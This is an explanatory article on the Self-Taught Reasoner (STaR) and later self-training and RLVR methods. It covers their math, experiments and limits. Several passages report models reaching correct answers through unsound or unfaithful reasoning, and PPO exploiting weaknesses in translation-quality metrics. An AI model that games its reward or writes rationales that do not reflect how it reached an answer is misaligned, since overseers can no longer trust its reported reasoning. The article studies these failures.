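# STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, and what it shows about AI improving itself

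## How does the Self-Taught Reasoner learn from its own reasoning?

The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, is a method for training a language model on reasoning the model itself has written. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues gave a model thousands of questions with known answers and had it write out its reasoning for each one. They discarded the reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest, then repeated the process with the improved model. People supplied the questions, the answers and about ten worked examples, and the model wrote everything else, which is why the authors describe STaR as a way for a language model to improve itself.

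A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pre-training on a huge body of text sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the parameters to make those examples more probable. A rationale, also called a chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, a model asked what to carry a small dog in becomes more likely to answer "basket" if it first writes "Baskets are designed to hold things".

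By 2022 researchers knew that rationales often improved answers, but both ways of getting a model to write good ones had drawbacks. One was to fine-tune the model on rationales that people had written, which was too expensive for most new kinds of problem. (Templates could produce rationales automatically, but only where someone already had a general solution.) The other was few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. This cost almost nothing, but models prompted this way generally scored well below models fine-tuned on a large set of questions and answers without rationales. STaR starts with few-shot prompting and uses it to build a large dataset of rationales that would be expensive to write by hand.

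### The loop, step by step

One pass through the following steps is a round.

1. The researchers place about ten questions, with rationales and answers, in front of each training question.
2. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
3. A program compares each answer with the answer key and keeps the rationales whose answers match. Nobody checks the reasoning.
4. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer as a hint and has the model write a new rationale. The authors call this rationalization. The program again keeps only the rationales that end in the correct answer.
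5. The program deletes the hint, so that the training example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
6. The researchers fine-tune the original model on both sets of rationales together.
7. The newly trained model goes back to step 2, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

The hint can simply mark the right answer. For a question about where to put grapes just before checking out, the program writes "(CORRECT)" beside "grocery cart", and the model has to explain why that answer makes sense. Without this step, the model eventually stops improving, because questions it keeps failing never enter the training set.

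In step 6, each round trains the original base model again, and only the data carry over from the improved version. The researchers did this to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. When they kept training the same model instead, accuracy on their main benchmark was about two points lower. STaR alternates between searching for solutions and imitating them, which the researchers say was inspired by an earlier technique called expert iteration.

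Suppose the model attempts 1,000 multiple-choice questions with five options each. In the first round it answers 360 correctly, so those 360 rationales pass the filter. Rationalization on the other 640 questions yields 300 more. The base model then trains on these 660 examples, and the remaining 340 questions contribute nothing. In the second round the improved model answers 600 questions unaided, and rationalization adds 200 of the remaining 400. The base model then trains afresh on these 800 examples, without the 660 rationales from the first round.

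Some of these rationales will be worthless. A model that wrote gibberish and picked options at random would still get 200 of the 1,000 questions right, and all 200 rationales would pass. With two options per question, 500 would pass. Suppose a more realistic model can solve 200 questions by reasoning and guesses on the other 800. It would guess 160 correctly, which makes up the 360 in the example, and 44% of those rationales would be unsound. On two-option questions, 600 of the same model's rationales would pass, 400 of them unsound.

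### Why filtering amounts to a reward

Steps 2, 3 and 6 approximate a form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded outputs more probable. Write $x_i$ for a question and $y_i$ for its correct answer. The model $M$ samples a rationale $\hat r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$, and it earns a reward of 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it does not. Zelikman and colleagues write the expected total reward as

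$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i, \hat y_i \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x_i)} \, \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$$

In words, $J$ is the number of questions the model should get right on average. To raise it, training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters increases $J$ fastest. The expectation is a sum, over every text the model could write, of that text's probability times its reward. Only the probability depends on the parameters. Substituting $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$ turns the differentiated sum back into an expectation:

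$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i, \hat y_i \sim p_M(\cdot \mid x_i)} \left[ \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i) \, \nabla \log p_M(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i) \right]$$

If the answer is wrong, the first factor is 0 and the sample adds nothing to the gradient. If it is right, the factor is 1, and the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on that rationale and answer. Discarding the failures is therefore the same as multiplying them by a reward of zero, so failed reasoning gets no penalty.

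STaR approximates this gradient in two ways. It uses greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step, so it makes only one attempt at each question and doesn't explore less probable lines of reasoning. It also takes many training steps on one batch of rationales before generating new ones. Rationalization departs further from the formula because it draws rationales from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where the model has the answer, instead of $p(r \mid x)$. The authors suggest treating this as an off-policy estimate, which learns from samples of a different distribution, but the algorithm doesn't weight the samples to correct for the difference.

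### The experiments of 2022

The main experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Addition gave the clearest result. The task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, and the rationale was a scratchpad showing the addition digit by digit, from last to first, with each carry. With few-shot prompting alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of STaR raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%. GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%.

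Without rationalization, the model stayed poor at sums of each length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. With rationalization, it improved on several lengths at once. The authors suspect that the hint makes addition unusually easy to rationalize, because every digit of the scratchpad except the carries already appears in the question or the answer, so the model mostly has to rearrange them. When the authors later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on.

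The other two tests used ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

| Accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, few-shot, with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
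| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0 | – |

The near-tie with GPT-3 is the paper's best-known result, but the 72.5% comes from the development set, the questions researchers use to check their progress. It is also the best result the authors saw once accuracy had levelled off. On the withheld test set, the model scored 64.9%. The authors point out that this set is known to be harder and that other models lose 5 to 8 points on it, so a drop of 7.6 points is within the usual range. The GPT-3 in the comparison also wrote no rationales, so it is fairer to say that a small model that reasons in writing nearly matched a much larger one that answers at once.

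Twenty crowdworkers also ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationale above the few-shot one, and 74% more likely to prefer it to one written by a person. The second figure mostly reflects bad human rationales. Zelikman, Wu and Goodman (2022) noted in the first version of *STaR* that the explanation "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times in one part of the human dataset.

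On GSM8K, STaR scored nearly twice as high as direct fine-tuning. Rationalization hardly mattered there, contributing only 1.2% of the training questions. These scores are very low by later standards. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B, a model about the size of GPT-J, scores 42.8% with a single attempt. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), three small models average 91.2% on the problems with one or two steps and 66.7% on those with seven or more.

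### What the loop depends on

STaR can only amplify reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. Few-shot accuracy has to be above chance in the first round, or the filter has nothing useful to pass on. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving this way even on addition.

The loop also needs correct answers to check against. One experiment replaced the answer key with a majority vote. The model answered each question several times, and its most common answer counted as correct. It reached 45.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA this way, and 42.1% when trained on every rationale with no filter. Both results beat few-shot prompting, so some of the gain seems to come from practice in writing rationales. With the answer key, however, the same model reached 68.8%, even without rationalization.

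Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR did worse when they tried to collect more correct answers by sampling several attempts per question at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more random. More answers came out right for the wrong reasons, and the scratchpads degenerated until the model stopped improving. On CommonsenseQA the harm was slight, half a point. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, did sample at a higher temperature, using Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming. They left out rationalization because in preliminary experiments it substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning. The two findings come from different models and tasks and may both be right. A stronger model probably writes less nonsense when its sampling is more random, and so needs hints less.

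Rationalization can also fail more crudely. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort security alerts into malicious and benign. When they gave it the correct label and asked for an explanation, it often replied, in effect, that the label was correct because the prompt had provided it. They wrote a more detailed prompt and had a second model discard any rationalization that did not read like independent analysis. Accuracy on validation data then rose from 72.0% to 81.7% over 25 rounds. The STaR paper warned that lucky guesses would produce many poor rationales in two-option tasks like this one, but the loop can evidently still raise accuracy there. The accuracy figures do not show how good the remaining rationales were.

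### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and published examples of faulty reasoning that reached the expected answer. In one, a man waits for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale argues that people wait for flights at airports, then concludes that the answer is "train station", which matches the answer key. The researchers trace this case to runs in which some training examples still contained hints, which taught the model that the hinted answer is always correct. In another, the model has to say where a dog is barking after a squirrel has run home. It observes that squirrels are not small dogs and answers "tree". On GSM8K, solutions much shorter than the reference were typically mistakes that happened to produce the right number.

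Later models do the same in harder mathematics. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards only for final answers. They sorted its unsound but correct solutions into six types. One type is illustrated by cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In another, which they call Miracle Steps, the derivation breaks down but the correct result appears anyway. To find the source of these results, they made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the Miracle Step problems, compared with 63% for the other types. This suggests that the model had often memorized the answer and did not rely on the derivation to reach it.

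They also gave larger models 32 questions on which every correct answer from the small model had rested on bad reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers rested on bad reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to provoke bad reasoning. This is a worry for a method like STaR because such solutions go straight into the next round's training data. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model may then appear to learn correct reasoning when it has only learned to produce correct answers.

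A rationale can also be sound but have no influence on the answer. The STaR paper also raised the possibility that the model might settle on an option immediately and then write a justification for it. Such a rationale is called unfaithful because it does not describe how the model arrived at its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this is after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later, related method that also checks only the final answer.

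They used two measures. For causal importance, they cut the rationale off after each of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer at once, and compared $p_k$, the probability of its eventual answer after $k$ tokens, with $p_T$, the probability after the whole rationale:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A score near zero means the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. To test sufficiency, they removed the answer from the rationale and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. The rationale passes if the second model reaches the same answer both times.

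Across 40 puzzle-like tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model became more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 and sufficiency on 17. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without a rationale. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, the model did about as well answering directly, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the rest, it scored 18 points higher with reasoning. In the most extreme case, a number puzzle, another model's entire rationale had shrunk to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

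The decline did not occur on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy there rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The most natural explanation is that rewarding only the answer improves the reasoning when the model cannot get the answer without it. STaR's results on addition fit this explanation, since a wrong scratchpad nearly always gives a wrong sum. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of good reasoning on CommonsenseQA, where a blind guess is right one time in five.

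Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. Adding either measure to the reward made the reasoning matter more and left accuracy about the same. Fine-tuning on a few dozen good rationales from a stronger model before the reinforcement learning improved both measures. It also raised accuracy on eight tasks where the measures had been near zero. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar recommendation in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, after training models with very few examples, partly wrong answer keys, or no key at all. Models whose steps did not support their answers quickly earned full reward on the training problems but improved little on new ones. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning beforehand fixed this, but fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not.

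## How did later methods change the training loop?

STaR's loop needs a source of solutions, a checker to filter them, and a training step that uses the remaining solutions to improve the model. Most later methods replaced only one of these. The loop is older than STaR and was first used on a board game, with a much stronger source of solutions than STaR's.

### Search as the expert

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The apprentice is a neural network that proposes a move immediately from a position. The expert is a tree search. In the paper's experiments, it simulated 10,000 continuations per move and chose the move it had explored most. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce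 positions, the expert searches those positions for good moves, and a new apprentice trains to predict the expert's choices. The search then uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to explore first, which makes the expert stronger too.

Using the network to guide the search matters a lot. The researchers first trained a network to imitate plain search until the two were about equal (the network won 87 of 162 games). Search guided by this network beat plain search in 97% of games, whereas plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, with 10,000 iterations per move on each side. The drawback is that search was orders of magnitude slower than running the network, so most of the computing time went into producing the expert's moves.

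STaR kept this alternation but dropped the tree search. Its expert is the model, helped by the filter and the hints. This takes far less computation, but it probably limits how much the model can improve in each round. Anthony and colleagues point out that the gap between apprentice and expert sets an upper bound on that improvement. Search widens the gap by finding moves the network would not have played, while a filter can only choose among solutions the model has already written.

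*ReST-MCTS* (2024) reintroduced tree search to the training loop. A second model scores partial solutions, the search follows the promising ones, and both models train on the results. The paper reports higher accuracy than other self-training methods, but does not show that the approach works outside mathematics or on tasks without a known answer.

### Checking without an answer key

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the answer key with a majority vote. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM wrote 32 rationales for each training question, then trained on every one that reached the most common answer.

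A vote among a model's attempts can be right even when most of the attempts are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but makes varied mistakes. In 32 attempts, the correct answer turns up about ten times. If no single mistake accounts for more than 5% of attempts, each wrong answer turns up once or twice, and the correct one wins easily. But if the model misreads the question in the same way in 40% of attempts, the wrong answer usually wins, and taking more attempts makes that more certain.

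Training raised single-attempt accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly the 74.4% that the original model achieved by voting. The trained model therefore got most of the benefit of voting from a single attempt. With voting, it reached 82.1%. Much of the improvement came from the rationales. When the researchers trained on the voted answers alone, single-attempt accuracy reached only 61.6%.

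These gains are much larger than those from STaR's own majority-vote experiment relative to its answer key. PaLM was a far stronger model than GPT-J, and wrong answers to a word problem can scatter over many numbers, while CommonsenseQA offers only four wrong options. Either difference could explain the better result. The method still has no way to detect a wrong majority. Huang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the votes were more often correct, so wrong majorities tend to contribute fewer rationales. But they ran only one round, so their results don't show whether errors would build up over several.

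Some tasks have no single correct answer to vote on. For translation, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences that gives each translation a score. ReST alternates two steps:

- **Grow:** the current model writes many translations of each sentence, and the researchers add them to the original data.
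- **Improve:** a filter keeps only the translations that score above a threshold, and the model trains on them. The threshold then rises, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, and the model trains again on the smaller, better set.

Generating translations takes the most computation, so several Improve steps reuse the translations from each Grow step. On a German–English benchmark, ordinary supervised training scored 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step with four Improve steps raised this to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1.

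The same reward model filtered the training data and produced these scores, so some of the gain may come from learning its quirks. When the researchers took the best of 200 samples, ReST got the maximum possible score, higher than the human reference translations. The reward model had probably reached its limit, rather than the translations being perfect. But human raters preferred ReST's translations to the supervised baseline's, so at least part of the improvement was real.

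### The loop as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM returns to marking each solution right or wrong, using an answer key for mathematics and test cases for programs. It samples 32 solutions per mathematics problem and 64 per programming problem, compared with STaR's single attempt. It trains on at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the data.

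They also explain why such a loop should work, by treating it as expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the correct solution. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $P_\theta(x)$ for the total probability of all correct solutions. For any distribution $q$ that covers only correct solutions,

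$$\log P_\theta(x) \;\ge\; -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p_\theta$ is from $q$ and equals zero when they match.

The expectation step, or E-step, picks the best $q$ for the current model. This is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions deleted and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_\theta(x)}$$

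Here $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. With this $q$, the two sides of the inequality are equal. The maximization step, or M-step, holds $q$ fixed and changes $\theta$ to reduce the divergence. This raises the right-hand side, which can never exceed the left-hand side, so the total log-probability of a correct solution across the training problems cannot fall. In practice, sampling and filtering approximate the E-step, and fine-tuning approximates the M-step.

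The guarantee covers only the training problems. Accuracy on those problems rose steadily from round to round, but accuracy on new ones did not. On the MATH competition problems, the larger PaLM 2 model gained 6.34 points on the test set, most of it in the first round. It scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the test score fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had only 2,342 training problems for APPS, compared with 7,500 for MATH.

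Repeating the loop still helped on MATH, where a single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%. A smaller PaLM 2 model improved more by training on the larger model's solutions than by running the loop on its own. The researchers think this is probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems. Similarly, in Hex, a stronger expert gave the apprentice more to learn.

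### What to do with the failures

All these filters discard wrong solutions, which also contain information. *V-STaR* (2024) uses both correct and incorrect solutions to train a second model, a verifier, to tell them apart. The main model still trains only on correct ones. For each new problem, the main model writes several solutions and the verifier picks the best. The paper reports better results than STaR in mathematics and programming. It also finds that direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse examples, produces better verifiers than the usual method. The method requires a second model and several attempts at every problem. The verifier's training labels are also flawed, because a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as a good example.

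Throwing failures away might also damage a model's sense of when it is wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that a model trained only on successes becomes overconfident because it never sees what a mistake looks like. To measure confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then sorted the answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

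$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of answers in a group that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the group's average confidence. A model that is 80% sure every time and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.2. The table gives results on MATH for six models before training, after STaR, and after EPICAR, the researchers' own method.

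| Model | Accuracy before → after STaR (%) | Error before | Error after STaR | Error after EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4 → 38.2 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7 → 43.2 | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9 → 49.5 | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3 → 3.5 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6 → 7.4 | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3 → 13.5 | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |

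Only Qwen-3-4B, whose calibration error nearly tripled after STaR, clearly fits the argument. The error for Qwen-3-8B fell slightly. The Llama models' errors hardly changed, but STaR hardly changed their accuracy either, so they are a weak test. Even the Qwen-3-4B result is mixed. Its confidence moved further from its real accuracy, but the chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 68% to 77%. Training only on successes can harm calibration, but these results don't show that it usually does.

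EPICAR keeps the failed solutions and also trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each of its own solutions is correct. This cut the error sharply for Llama-3-3B and left all four models of 3 billion parameters or more better calibrated than STaR did, but it made the two smallest models worse.

### Thinking at every token

The methods so far all start from a list of problems. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary web pages instead. The model writes a short hidden thought after every token of a text, and training rewards the thoughts that make the next few tokens easier to predict. The rest of the page therefore replaces the answer key. For example, on a page explaining how to make magnesium nitride, a thought that recalls the reaction helps the model predict that the next step is to heat the metal.

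Quiet-STaR writes a separate thought at every position in a text. Writing them one at a time would be far too slow, but a language model can predict a next token at every position in a single pass. Quiet-STaR therefore extends all the thoughts together, one token per pass, while preventing the thoughts from affecting one another. A 256-token passage with 12-token thoughts takes 12 passes instead of 3,072, although each pass requires more computation.

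An untrained thought mostly gets in the way, so the model also needs a way to ignore it. A small added network, the mixing head, looks at the model's internal state with and without the thought and outputs a weight $w$. The final prediction combines the two sets of logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities:

$$\ell = w\,\ell_{\text{thought}} + (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{no thought}}$$

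To decide which thoughts to reinforce, the model writes several at the same position and compares them. If $p_j$ is the probability the mixed prediction gives to the real next tokens after thought $j$, and $\bar p$ is the average over the thoughts at that position, the reward is

$$r_j = \log p_j - \log \bar p$$

A thought earns a positive reward only if it helps more than the other thoughts it is compared with. Quiet-STaR drops the negative rewards because the researchers found that this made training more stable, so it learns only from successful attempts, as STaR does.

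Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B to generate thoughts as it predicted the text of mathematical web pages, then had it answer questions directly, without written reasoning or any training on the tasks. Accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, and longer thoughts produced larger gains. Training on general web text instead raised accuracy less, to 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA. On average, the thoughts did little to improve the model's predictions, but they helped with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem.

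Quiet-STaR requires a lot of computation because the model generates a whole thought before each token of its output. Ordinary written reasoning is also much more effective than hidden thoughts alone. On a sample of 128 GSM8K problems, the original Mistral model got 40.6% right by writing out eight solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. Adding hidden thoughts raised that to 47.7%, so they are more useful as an addition to written reasoning than as a replacement. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to remove the extra computation by training in stages, ending with reinforcement learning that returns the model to ordinary prediction without thought tokens.

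### From rounds to continuous updates

Even methods that work in rounds differ in which model they train each time. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes those that retrain the base model, such as STaR, ReST-EM and V-STaR, from those that continue training the latest model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming problems. Both did about equally well on APPS, but retraining the base model gave substantially better results on HumanEval, a different set of problems.

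Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use STaR's separate training rounds. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. As in STaR, the model writes out its reasoning and an automatic check of the result decides the reward, so nobody has to write the rationales. But RLVR updates the model after each small batch of answers and uses the updated model to write the next batch. The model also learns from answers that fail the check.

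DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of $K$ answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. GRPO compares that reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

The update then follows the average of $A_i \nabla \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, with some limits on how much the model can change at once. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the wrong ones less probable. If six are correct, the weights become +0.58 and −1.73. Successes and failures therefore both count for more when they are rare. STaR's filter would give each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong one 0 in both cases.

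Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward gives wrong answers negative weights, but with fresh samples it leaves the average gradient the same. Probabilities must sum to 1, so making correct answers more likely already makes wrong ones less likely. The subtraction mainly reduces the noise that comes from using only a few samples. The larger practical difference is that STaR keeps training on one batch of successful samples while the model changes, whereas RLVR keeps sampling and checking answers from the current model.

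This constant sampling takes a lot of computation, and in 2023 it did not clearly improve results. In the German–English test, Gulcehre and colleagues also tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm with continuous updates. It scored 71.6, against 77.8 for ReST with one Grow step and a similar amount of data. They noticed that PPO quickly learned to exploit weaknesses in two other automatic measures of translation quality. An exact check of a mathematical answer is harder to exploit, which may be one reason continuous updates suit RLVR better.

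Researchers now use both forms. In 2026, Yeom and colleagues still described iterative self-training like STaR and ReST as a dominant approach, while Yu and colleagues used RLVR to study reasoning quality. *ReST-RL* (2025) combines the two forms. A filter selects promising partial solutions, and reinforcement learning trains the model on new ways to finish them. This method beat plain GRPO on several programming benchmarks.

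GRPO also shares a limit with STaR's filter. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

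## Can a model learn this way to solve problems it could not solve before?

Filtering a model's own solutions makes the correct ones more likely but doesn't create new ones. A model can solve a problem it couldn't solve before only if it applies something it learned from other problems. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

If a model trains on a single problem, and both the filter and the training are perfect, it keeps its old distribution over solutions, but with the wrong ones deleted and the rest scaled up, as in ReST-EM's E-step. For example, if the model solves the problem by one method in 6% of attempts, by another in 2%, and fails in the rest, then after training it uses the first method in 75% of attempts and the second in 25%. A third method that had zero probability before training would still have zero probability. A second round would change nothing, because every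 solution the model produces now passes the filter.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so "zero" here means too unlikely to turn up in any practical number of attempts. More importantly, real training covers many problems at once, and the same parameters produce all the solutions. Suppose a hard problem takes three steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem in 0.1% of attempts. If it learns each step separately from easier problems and gets each one right 90% of the time, it will solve the hard problem in 73% of attempts. STaR's progress on addition, one digit length at a time, probably worked like this.

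### When the loop has something to amplify

In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked out how good a model has to be for the loop to start improving it. In their simplified setting, a solution has a fixed number of steps, each step depends only on the one before, and the filter checks only the final answer. They proved that the loop improves a model that beats random guessing at every step. It also improves a model that is at chance on exactly one step and better than chance on the others, but it stalls if the model is at chance on two steps.

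Their smallest example shows why. It has two steps with two options each, and two mistakes cancel out to give the right answer. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%. Both kinds pass the filter, but 69% of the attempts that pass are sound (36 out of 52), so training on them raises the model's accuracy on each step to 69%. The next two rounds raise it to 84% and then 96%, and unsound solutions become rarer each time.

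If the model gets one step right 50% of the time and the other 60%, then 30% of all attempts pass the filter with sound reasoning and 20% pass with two mistakes. After one round of training, the model gets each step right 60% of the time, and the loop continues from there. If both steps start at 50%, sound and unsound solutions pass equally often and the model learns nothing.

The proof assumes that training reproduces the filtered data exactly. When Chang and colleagues ran the loop on small language models, accuracy rose faster than predicted, because the models gave extra probability to whatever appeared most often in the data. This speeds up learning when the most common steps are correct, but it can also make the models stop producing rarer solutions.

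### Do base models already have the solutions?

To find out whether a solution was already within reach, researchers give the model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt may still solve the problem at least once almost every time it gets a few hundred attempts. For example, a 2% chance of success per attempt gives about a 73% chance of at least one success at $k=64$ attempts and 99% at $k=256$.

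Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

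To check whether the base model had just guessed correctly in one of its hundreds of attempts, the researchers read its rationales for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one rationale was valid. Lucky guesses also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests. The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely and loses some of the rarer ones. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation, stayed well above its base model even at large $k$.

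A smaller test supports the same conclusion. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In a second model of the same size, much of the early gain came from putting the answer in the format the grader expected. But longer training also raised accuracy with formatting ignored, from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps.

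### Evidence that training extends a model's reach

A falling pass@k score can hide gains, because it combines newly solved problems with those the model can no longer solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on about 7,500 competition problems and had it attempt each of 976 new problems 256 times. Before training, the model could not solve 265 of the new problems. By the end of training, it could solve 38 of those 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the other 711.

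The losses are better supported than the gains. A problem with a tiny chance of success can easily go from no correct attempts to one by chance, without any change in the model. The researchers calculated that luck is an unlikely explanation once there are five correct attempts. Only 3 of the 38 gains met that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses.

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from a puzzle in which every step can be checked. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters, for example by replacing "ae" with "c". They then asked it to reduce long strings to a single letter. On the harder problems, going one step at a time would exceed the 256-token limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can replace "bae" with "a"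 directly.

The original model solved none of 32 problems from the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each. Further training with filtered fine-tuning, which closely resembles STaR without rationalization, improved the model faster at first than reinforcement learning with GRPO, but then levelled off. The model trained with GRPO kept improving and eventually solved problems from these levels within 16 attempts.

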